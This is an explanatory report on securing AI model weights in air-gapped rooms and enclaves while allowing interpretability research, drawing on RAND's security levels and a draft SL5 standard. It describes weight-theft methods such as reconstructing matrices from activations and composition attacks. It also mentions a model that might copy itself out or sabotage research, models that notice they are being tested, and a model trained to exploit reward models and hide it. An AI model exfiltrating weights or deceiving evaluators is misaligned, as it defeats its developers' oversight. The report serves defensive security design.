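# Air-gapped rooms for research on AI model weights, and controls on what leaves them

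## What are model weights, and what does an air gap do?

An isolated room for AI research is a guarded room whose computers hold a model's weights and have no connection to any outside network. Researchers inside can run any code they like on the model, but strict controls govern what they may take out, and no unauthorised electronic device may enter or leave. The room is modelled on those in which governments handle classified material. It is meant to let people study the inside of an advanced AI model without giving anyone the chance to steal a copy.

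### A model as a file

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them. To train the model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "parameters" for everything a model learns this way, and lists weights and "biases" (another kind of learned number) as examples. Most writing on security calls all of them weights.

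Running a finished model costs much less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND that shaped this debate, lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights. One is computing power, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights themselves. RAND compared this with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those prices are old now, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is what makes theft attractive.

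Someone who steals a model can also get around the developer's restrictions. When people use a model through the developer's online service, the developer can monitor the traffic and cut off abusers, and the model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's first author explained that neither safeguard is effective after a theft. The thief runs the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

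That second step is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had published. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. A bigger model would presumably cost more to alter, but still a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Researchers have also stripped safeguards from a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights secret is not complete protection. But the developer still runs that service and can shut it down.

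Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and retrieving the stolen copy would not help because the thief can make more for almost nothing. RAND cited press reports of two leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and counted at least one as the irreversible loss of a model that then ranked among the best.

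Nevo said the release of better models makes a theft matter less for some worries than for others. In a race between countries for the most capable systems, a stolen model gives a country an advantage, perhaps of years, that shrinks with time. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, the release of a better one a few months later does not reduce that danger.

### How big the file is

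The size of the file follows from two quantities, the number of parameters and the precision, meaning the number of bits that store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits it takes 1 TB, and at 4 bits 500 gigabytes (GB). The 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

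Using fewer bits rounds the weights more coarsely and loses some quality, but developers often accept this because the model then costs less to run. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their original size. So the 500 GB version is a working model, and a thief willing to repair the damage to the model afterwards can shrink the file much further.

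RAND considered the size of these files an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than one of a few pages. This is true over a network, but size is much less of an obstacle to someone standing next to the computer, since shops sell 2 TB drives that fit in a shirt pocket.

Model weights are too large for anyone to memorise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, contrasts the weights, which a developer can isolate as a single digital object, with the techniques for building a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in one conversation. A sealed room may keep the weights in, but it can do far less about the techniques researchers remember when they leave.

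### What an air gap is

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. The glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, CNSS (2015), defines it more exactly as a boundary between two systems where the systems have no physical connection and data crosses "only manually, under human control". An air gap by this definition allows data to cross, as long as a person carries it.

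The wording could allow a radio link, which is arguably not a physical connection. Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly" in a message to a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for website certificates (quoted in Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*). Wilson's other draft ruled out all connections and required "human intervention and a transfer device" to move any data. That definition is more useful here because it identifies the concern, which is a person moving data on a device.

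The transfer device is usually removable media, meaning portable storage that a person can attach to a computer and then take away. The *removable media* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists optical discs, external drives, tapes, flash memory devices and memory cards as examples.

Egress is any flow of data out of a protected environment, authorised or not. Exfiltration is unauthorised egress. *Exfiltration* (2025), from the open-source software security foundation OpenSSF, repeats NIST's short definition, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". A researcher who leaves with an approved chart has caused egress, while leaving with the weights on a memory card without approval is also exfiltration.

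The distinction matters because a defender can limit egress without being able to tell which part of it is theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method. A fixed cap on how much data can leave in a given period is called an egress budget. The guarantee holds only if the cap covers every route out, including storage devices that people carry out.

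A firewall filters a live connection, so a network behind one is not air-gapped, though people sometimes describe it that way. The firewall inspects traffic and blocks whatever its rules forbid, but the cable or radio link is still there, and security depends on the rules being right and the firewall having no flaw that an attacker can exploit. RAND cites a 2019 case in which a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One let an intruder reach the bank account information of 80,000 customers. The same mistake on a disconnected network would not have exposed the data, because the intruder's traffic would have had no path in.

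Commercial usage blurs this further. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists a "logical" air gap, in which the systems share a network and only encryption or access rules keep them apart. This is more like a firewall than an air gap. It also describes an intermediate case, in which separate systems are in the same place, perhaps on the same rack, but don't share a network. This is a real air gap, but a person with a cable could connect the systems in seconds.

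### Who might try, and how hard

The protection weights need depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, catalogued 38 methods of attack, and sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each giving the protection needed against the attacker category with the same number. The table uses RAND's definitions as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

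| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
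| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions (OC4) | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacker it is designed against, or most of that attacker's attempts. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought RAND's list of measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

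RAND reserves the air gap for SL5, the top level of this scale. At that level, it would keep weights on a completely isolated network except where the developer needs them to serve customers. In 2024, RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

Work towards SL5 has since started. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the large AI developers, published the first draft of a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an air-gapped network for building and using the most sensitive models, and is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. In an undated project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group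 writes that current best practice at the leading developers falls short of SL5.

### Three ways to lose the weights

RAND categorizes attackers by their resources. For designing a room, it is more useful to categorize them by their position, and there are three main ones.

An outsider may reach the network from far away. Brown and colleagues model an outsider who has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but who is "not a physical insider" and cannot plug in a USB drive, and so must smuggle the file out through the server's own connection. An air gap is most effective against this kind of attacker because it removes both the way in and the way out. The outsider then needs a person or an object to cross the gap.

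An insider already has legitimate access inside the air gap. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Protection against them begins at SL3. Nevo gives the example of an AI company head who has 50 employees and is 98% sure that each of them would not leak the weights. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only ten can, it falls to about 18%. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', and the 98% is illustrative, so the result is not a forecast. But it explains why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

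The third possibility is malware, hostile software that an honest person carries in without knowing it. Nevo described attackers who scatter USB sticks in an organisation's car park and wait for someone to plug one in. Nevo also described a USB cable, sold for $180, that hides a device which lets an attacker control the computer by radio. The person who brings in such an object may have passed every background check, so vetting does not help. The malware then has to get the data out, either by radio or on the next device that leaves.

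These cases overlap in practice, since an outsider such as a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer threat, the AI model itself, which might try to copy itself out or sabotage research. They class it as a distinct form of insider threat and leave measures specific to it for later versions of the standard.

For most work on a model, developers can guard fairly well against insiders by never giving them direct access to the weight file. RAND observes that most uses do not need flexible read access to the full weights, so a developer can have people work through a narrow, copy-resistant interface instead. The main kind of research that does not fit such an interface is interpretability, which tries to understand what a model computes internally. Interpretability researchers write new code all the time and run it directly on the weights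 and on the values the model produces as it runs. A program that can read every weight to draw a chart can also write every weight to a disk, and charting and copying may look exactly alike until the program starts writing.

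## Why does some research need the weights themselves?

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs. A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through layers, each of which multiplies it by matrices of weights, applies simple functions, and adds the result to the vector it received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the vector's length is the model's hidden width. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

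A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They differ for every token of every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. White-box access lets a researcher see both, while black-box access shows only the outputs. Most interpretability research tries to explain activations, so it isn't obvious that researchers need the weights, and for some operations they don't.

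### Recording activations

The simplest operation is to run text through the model and save the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. Researchers often then fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the vector, such as whether the model is lying. This requires reading activations, but not the weights, and doesn't require changing anything.

A narrow interface can supply the internal values that probes need. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a software package for running probes on live models. Users of the package declare in advance which layers, which of four types of value and which token positions each probe will receive. A security team could require the same kind of declaration for access to a guarded model. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reads the residual stream of very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection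 probes over 371 samples on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes.

But activations can give away weights. Suppose an interface returns both the vector x that enters a weight matrix W and the vector y = Wx that comes out. If x has d entries, a user can collect d independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, put the matching outputs in a matrix Y, and solve:

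W = YX⁻¹

At a width of 16,384, that takes 16,384 tokens of text, about as much as a long magazine article, though rounding errors would increase the number. Readings of the residual stream alone are safer, because several matrices and non-linear functions lie between one layer and the next. So an interface that returns activations protects the weights from being copied only if the security team limits which activations it returns, or how many.

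### Computing gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some number inside the model, or in its input, changed slightly. The computer calculates it by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers, using the weights at each step. Researchers use gradients to find what an answer depended on, to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and to fine-tune models.

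RAND sketched an interface for trusted researchers with two functions. One accepts input vectors and returns the final layer's results. The other accepts gradients at the final layer and returns gradients at the input. RAND suggested the interface for fine-tuning, and it would also help researchers search for harmful inputs. It does not return gradients at the layers in between, which much interpretability research needs.

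Widening such an interface is risky. RAND warned that code which reads a single weight by its index is enough to steal the model, because a user can run it for every index. It gave the same warning about letting users run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores an output during training) and see the result. A user could write a "loss" that equals a chosen weight.

### Editing values and running the model again

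A probe can detect a property that the model never uses. To find out whether an activation matters, researchers change it partway through the computation and see whether the output changes. They call this steering when they add a vector and ablation when they remove something.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, edited the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When they gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", it usually completed the couplet with "rabbit". They had evidence that the rhyme was already present in the activations at the line break. They built a vector for the difference between a rabbit and a mouse and added it there. The model then often ended on "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

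An edit like this changes activations for one run and leaves the weights unchanged. The user only has to send a vector, a layer and a position, so a narrow interface such as vLLM-Lens can support it. A narrow interface becomes a problem when researchers want to edit something its designers did not expect. The tool's developers say that it is less flexible than older software and currently works only on the residual stream.

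### Training sparse autoencoders

One coordinate of the residual stream rarely means anything by itself, because models seem to pack more concepts into a vector than it has coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to unpack them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

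Here x is an activation vector from the model, and f is a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. The function σ sets small values to zero, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and the W and b terms are the autoencoder's own weights. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of features in use. This produces a dictionary of directions, many of which correspond to something a person can name.

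Researchers can train an autoencoder on saved activations without access to the weights, but they need an enormous number of activations. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. They also adjusted a few of the autoencoders by passing gradients back through the Gemma model, so that the features would matter for the model's predictions as well as for reconstructing its activations. This step requires running the autoencoder and the model together.

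### Tracing circuits

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for tracing those links and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that imitates part of the model's computation across all its layers. This took activations from every layer, and about 16 billion tokens for the largest version. For a particular prompt, they then held the model's attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed, so that the direct effect of one feature on another became linear. A backward pass from each feature gave the strength of its links to earlier ones:

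link strength = activation of the earlier feature × its weight on the later one

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers kept only the most influential. They then ablated features in the real model to see whether the predicted effects appeared. Over 20 prompts, the correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, which is good, but the graph could still be wrong about particular links.

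An interface could in principle offer all of this if it returned activations from every layer, allowed edits at any layer, and ran a backward pass in which the user chose which parts of the model to hold fixed. But nobody would have known to build that backward pass before someone invented the method that needs it. An interface designed around existing techniques can support audits that use them, but it will often hinder people developing new ones.

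### Methods that use the weights directly

Some methods cannot work without the weights. Parameter decomposition, for example, breaks weight matrices into simpler parts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, into 442,368 components. The method has to process every matrix it explains, so it cannot be used through an interface that hides the matrices.

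The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs even more access to the weights, because researchers have to make two more copies of the model under study and alter them. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other, which keeps only the earlier layers, turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train the pair so that the second activation matches the first, then read the descriptions. The finished tool contains a model with the same architecture as the original, so a security team would presumably have to guard it just as closely.

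### How much data the work produces

Even where a method only reads activations, the volume of data is a problem. Take a model with a hidden width of 16,384 and store each value in two bytes:

- one token at one layer: 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, or about 33 KB
- a billion tokens at one layer: about 33 TB
- a billion tokens at a hundred layers: about 3.3 petabytes (PB), or 3,300 TB

The text itself would take only about 2 GB, since a token of text fits in two bytes.

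A width of 16,384 is large. The seven models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, have widths of 2,048 to 5,120. But smaller models still produce a lot of data. For *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), researchers saved one layer's activations for a billion tokens, using a Qwen model with nine billion parameters and a width of 4,096. At 16 bits per value, the activations take up 8.2 TB, while the model's weights take up about 18 GB.

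The largest projects also use more text. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes recording activations from a single layer of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking over three billion tokens. These activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations to build autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. For the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025) reports storing about 110 PB of data. The weights of those five models total roughly 90 GB at 16 bits, so the project stored over a million times as much data as the models contain.

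Researchers can reduce these volumes considerably. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, rescaled each coordinate and stored activations at 4 bits per value, a quarter of the usual 16. On GPT-2 small, an autoencoder trained on the compressed data kept 38% of the original features, more than the 23% kept by retraining on the uncompressed data with a different random seed. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that going over a smaller set of activations several times can cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. If both savings held for a very large model, the 33 TB in the example would shrink to between 130 GB and 1 TB. That is still comparable to the 500 GB that a trillion-parameter model takes up at 4 bits per parameter, and it covers only one layer.

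Another way to save space is to compute activations during training, as they are needed, instead of storing them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a software library that offers this option for training cross-layer transcoders. No disks are needed to hold the activations, but the training program has to keep pace with the running model, so the two must be close together.

The analysis therefore has to run where the weights are. Yeung notes that training one autoencoder on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model can require reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. A connection that fast to a researcher outside could carry out the 500 GB model in about eight minutes. Monitoring would be little help, because stolen weights would be hard to distinguish from the constant stream of numbers the connection is meant to carry. If the researchers' programs run inside, only their results have to come out,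 and a chart or a table of scores is far smaller than the model.

### Why existing software breaks the rules

RAND's rules for SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, forbid even authorised users from reading the weights directly. RAND observed that many existing workflows, including "popular software for debugging and interpretability research", break this rule by giving full access to the weights.

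RAND did not name any programs, but typical tools such as TransformerLens show why the problem is common. The researcher's script loads the model into its own memory and can then print, change or save any matrix. This is convenient for research, but SL3 forbids that kind of access.

Researchers also change the software that runs the model. To record Kimi K2 Thinking's activations overnight, Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models, to copy them off the chips without slowing the computation. A machine with eight chips could then process 14,000 tokens per second. A developer could have its security team review every such change before the code gets access to the weights, but that would make research slow. RAND's rules also allow arbitrary code if the output is tightly capped or the network is isolated.

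### Do outside auditors need the same access?

Developers and governments sometimes ask outsiders to check a model for dangerous abilities or hidden flaws. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed that auditors of leading models had mostly been limited to sending prompts and reading the answers. They argued that white-box access, which includes access to the weights, lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model's safeguards, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also wanted auditors to see the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

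Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish put the case more strongly in an opinion piece, calling black-box methods ad hoc and shallow and writing that interpretability is "almost impossible without gradient access". That is true of circuit tracing and of the more powerful searches for harmful inputs, but it is too broad a claim about interpretability, because probes, steering and most autoencoder training do not need gradients through the model.

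More recently, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was registering conversations as tests, as part of Anthropic's audit before the model's release. A model that does so may behave better than it would in real use. The researchers ran 16 sets of test conversations and had another model grade descriptions produced from the activations. In ten sets, more than 5% of conversations showed such signs. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its writing, so an auditor reading only the text would have found nothing. No one can verify these readings, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. But the measured awareness generally fell when they made the tests more realistic, as it should if the method works.

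They also ran an experiment with a known answer. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training, and to conceal this. AI agents with various tools then tried to discover what was wrong with it. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the model had learned about the errors from planted documents, and agents that could search the original training text found these documents almost immediately and did not benefit further from looking inside the model. This result supports Casper and colleagues' request for access to training data as much as it supports access to weights.

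*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits on different grounds. They test the actual system as people will use it, they work on any kind of model, and auditors can easily repeat them. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. It also points out that developers hesitate to grant stronger access because it brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system.

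Partial white-box access is often a reasonable compromise. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying can send a probe through an interface like vLLM-Lens and get back a score without seeing the weights. This works best when the auditor already knows what to look for and has labelled examples to train the probe on. It is less useful for an open-ended search, or for a method that needs its own copies of the model. The developer could run such a method and pass on the results, but then the auditor has to trust the developer it is auditing.

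Volkov and colleagues instead proposed bringing auditors to the weights, in secure reading rooms modelled on SCIFs (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities), where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Auditors would hand over their phones at the door and have full access to the model inside, but taking any data out would be very hard.

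## How would researchers work with weights inside an isolated network?

The reading room that Volkov and colleagues proposed is close to one of three arrangements, labelled A, B and C, that RAND suggests for SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. At SL3, nobody may read the weights directly, so authorised users have to work through a setup that makes copying hard. A developer's security team can reject any of RAND's suggestions or add others. Every copy of the weights needs this protection, because a thief will target the least protected one.

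Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, although none had said so publicly.

### Alternative A: functions that the security team has vetted

Under alternative A, researchers call functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse, and never run their own code on the weights. The simplest function is the one the public already uses, which takes text and returns the model's next token or its scores for the possible tokens. Trusted researchers might get a few more functions, such as ones for fine-tuning.

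Certifying a function is hard because one that is harmless when used once can be disastrous when used a trillion times. RAND gives the example of code that reads one weight by its index. At a million readings per second, a loop running that code would copy a trillion weights in less than twelve days.

A reviewer would probably catch that one. Other functions are less obvious. Suppose the interface refuses to return single weights but will return the average of any thousand or more, which sounds reasonable for drawing charts. A user asks for the average of the first 1,000 weights, then for the average of the first 1,001, and calculates:

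weight 1,001 = (1,001 × second average) − (1,000 × first average)

If the averages come with enough decimal places, the user can repeat this for every other weight. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, in which someone combines permitted operations to do something that isn't permitted. The security team therefore has to consider every sequence of calls, as well as each function by itself.

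### Alternative B: any code, but little output

Alternative B lets researchers run whatever they like on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data can leave. In RAND's sketch, researchers send code and data in through a one-way connection. Results return through a second connection, slow enough that a year's output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights.

With an output limit, unlike with vetted functions, nobody has to understand the code, because the limit applies equally to a program written to steal the model. Researchers can also stay at their own desks. But they can only get small outputs, and a lot of interpretability work consists of looking through many charts and examples for something odd. RAND warns that people could use up their allowance by accident, and says that developers may need to build tools that send less data.

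### Alternative C: any code and any output, inside a room

Alternative C removes both restrictions. Engineers can run arbitrary code on the weights and produce unlimited output, as long as they work on an isolated computer or network. Someone has to disable every external connection, including USB and Bluetooth, and guards have to make sure that no storage or other electronic device enters or leaves the room. Researchers can fill the room's disks with activations or copies of the weights, but they can't take the disks out.

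RAND calls this approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but says it costs more than the others and is difficult to scale. RAND would let up to 50 people use such a network, compared with up to 100 under alternative B, which caps output.

The arrangement relies on RAND's stated assumption that people can't carry much data out by non-digital means such as memory and paper. This assumption is safe for weights. A 4-bit weight has sixteen possible values, so a person could write it down as a single character. Copying a trillion weights at one character per second, nonstop, would take almost 32,000 years.

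A printer would do much better, since a sheet of A4 printed at 600 dots per inch, with one bit per dot, could in theory hold about 4 MB. The 500 GB version of a trillion-parameter model would fit on roughly 115,000 sheets, which weigh more than half a tonne. A guard would notice that much paper, but might not notice many people each taking out a few sheets a day.

RAND warns that guards may find it harder over time to be sure nobody is carrying any digital technology. Alternative C fails if even one storage device gets through with a copy of the weights on it.

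Researchers can remember the techniques behind a model after they leave the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to the weights can itself reveal some of these techniques. So a researcher who spends a month studying a model in the room may leave with valuable knowledge that a guard's search would not find.

It is also not entirely clear how freely researchers could run code under alternative C. Other SL3 rules require a security review before anyone carries out a "sensitive" action, which RAND defines to include direct access to the weights. A cautious security team could read this as requiring a review of every experiment in the room, though RAND presumably did not intend that, because there would then be little point in permitting arbitrary code.

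### RAND's completely isolated network

At SL5, RAND lets developers keep weights in one of two places. The first is a tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. No such device exists yet. RAND expects developers to use these devices to serve customers. They would be of little use for interpretability, because they would do "nothing more" than run and fine-tune the model.

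The other is a completely isolated network. RAND expects it to host training and some or all research, and gives interpretability as an example of research that needs to be there. This is alternative C at a larger scale with stricter rules. Any information that leaves, including paper documents, needs approval from several people and counts towards a monthly cap. Almost all work happens in person, and nobody works alone. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to find a fault, even if a critical system breaks down.

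SL5 also includes the rules from lower levels, including SL4's rule that only trusted applications may run on devices with access to the weights. Each application needs a thorough security review. RAND says that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. Developers would have to put great effort into securing them or write their own. It is open to interpretation whether a script that a researcher has just written counts as an "application". But RAND's network designed to stop the most dangerous attackers is clearly less permissive than its room designed to stop ordinary ones.

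### Weight Enclaves

The draft SL5 Standard of March 2026 places Weight Enclaves inside an air-gapped network called the SL5 Network. The enclaves hold the weights of "covered models", which are models that pass a capability threshold the developer has set. All work that needs direct access to those weights happens in an enclave, including training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out a model's internal mechanisms).

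The SL5 Network can cover several sites joined by encrypted links, and Thiergart and colleagues mention remote offices in places like San Francisco. One reason, Thiergart says in a talk, is that putting engineers and data centres in the same place would require leading engineers to move to the desert, and "none of them want to do that".

An enclave has to fit within one facility. A developer can have several enclaves but is not allowed to connect them by network. If one enclave needs to send another more data than its outbound limit permits, someone has to carry it there on encrypted storage. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. They suggest that sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day by courier, but call this idea speculative. They have also not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room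 or building.

The enclaves that the draft describes as air-gapped are isolated from the outside world, but not quite from the rest of the SL5 Network. Code enters an enclave over a connection, and the model's answers leave over one, with hardware that limits the outward flow. In practice, an enclave is a version of RAND's alternative B inside a larger air gap.

Thiergart and colleagues designed this mainly for a developer whose models are starting to do AI research by themselves. Such a model runs inside an enclave, because that is where its weights are, but the experiments it writes run outside, on confined machines with few privileges elsewhere in the SL5 Network. That lets the developer run large amounts of machine-written code without people checking all of it first, and keeps the unchecked code away from the weights. Less capable models can also run outside the enclaves and carry out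 experiments from a plan that a covered model wrote.

This would restrict audits by AI agents, like those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran. Under the draft, agents could still examine a less sensitive model freely, but any code they wrote to examine a covered model's weights would first have to be tested and approved.

### Free code or signed code

The same restriction applies to human researchers, so the draft conflicts with RAND's alternative C, which would let researchers run arbitrary code in the room. Thiergart and colleagues put interpretability work in the enclave but prohibit "interactive coding environments" there, and they require all code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it goes in.

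To sign a program, an approver uses a secret key to calculate a long number, called a signature, from the program file. The chips that run the model check the signature before they run the program, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A valid signature proves that someone approved exactly this file, though they may not have understood it.

Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft, still version 0.1, on 4 June 2026. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* from that edition still places mechanistic interpretability in the enclaves and requires all code there to be tested and signed.

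For example, a researcher might suspect that a model detects when someone is testing it, and want to find where in the model this happens.

Under alternative C, the researcher arrives at one o'clock, leaves a phone and a watch in a locker, passes a search and sits down at a terminal. The researcher works in a notebook, a program for writing and running code a few lines at a time and seeing each result. The researcher runs two hundred test prompts and two hundred ordinary ones through the model and plots the activations from one layer, which form two clusters. An hour later the researcher has a chart for every layer, and the clusters separate abruptly at the fortieth. The researcher writes a function that switches off parts of that layer one at a time, fixes a bug in it, finds one part that matters, and can print that part's weights with one more line of code.

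By five o'clock the researcher has run perhaps thirty pieces of code. Nobody could have written most of them by lunchtime, because each depended on the result of the one before. The researcher is searched again before leaving with a page of handwritten notes.

Under the draft Standard, the researcher might work in a secured office hundreds of miles from the weights. The first script takes half an hour to write. The researcher tries it on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, where the rules allow quick experiments, then submits it for testing and signing. Once it passes, the enclave runs it and sends back a chart with two clusters. The researcher then wants to look at the other layers and, after that, switch off parts of the model, and each new script has to go through the same process. RAND's SL4 rules suggest a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to a weight interface's code. If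 enclave approvals took that long, thirty steps that each depended on the last would take six working weeks.

Researchers could adapt by writing one long script in advance that covers every layer and part of the model and summarises the results inside the enclave. This would recover much of the time lost on routine work. But long scripts are harder to review than short ones, and a script written in advance can't include follow-up tests for results nobody expected.

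In return for the delay, signed code stops some attacks that free code doesn't.

| Attack | Free code in an isolated room | Signed code in a Weight Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider tries to break in over the internet | There is no connection to use | There is no connection to use |
| A researcher writes the weights to a file | This is easy, and the search at the door has to stop the file from leaving | Testers may spot the code, and the hardware limit keeps the file from leaving by network |
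| A researcher smuggles in a storage device | Disabled ports and the search have to stop it | The same defences apply, and an unsigned copying program will not run |
| A software library contains malware | It runs with full access to the weights, but still needs a way out | Testers may find it; if they don't, it runs with a valid signature |
| Someone tampers with the model or an experiment | Nothing in the arrangement prevents this | The attacker has to get the change past the testers |
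| Someone combines approved programs to extract weights | The attacker has no need to, since any program can read them | This can work unless the chips also check how programs are combined |

The two rules differ partly because they are meant for different attackers. Alternative C belongs to SL3, where RAND asks for two independent layers of security, compared with eight at SL5. Independent means that each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If any code can run in the room, security relies very heavily on the search at the door.

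RAND limited its report to theft, but Thiergart and colleagues also worry about sabotage by attackers who corrupt a model or mislead the people developing it. Searching people as they leave the room doesn't prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't have to carry anything out.

Signing adds less protection against theft over the network. In the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, the June text on outbound data, the hardware limit is supposed to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". If the limit works, it also prevents theft by unsigned code. Signing therefore has to be justified as a defense against sabotage and against people who carry data out by hand, and as another layer in case the limit fails.

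As a compromise, a developer could set aside one enclave for interpretability research, with its own copy of the model that is never used for anything else, and allow notebooks there. Tampering with that copy could spoil the research but could not affect the models the developer relies on. Strict searches and the hardware limit would have to prevent theft. The draft as written does not permit this arrangement, and the developer would have one more copy of the weights to guard, but research could continue at close to its normal speed.

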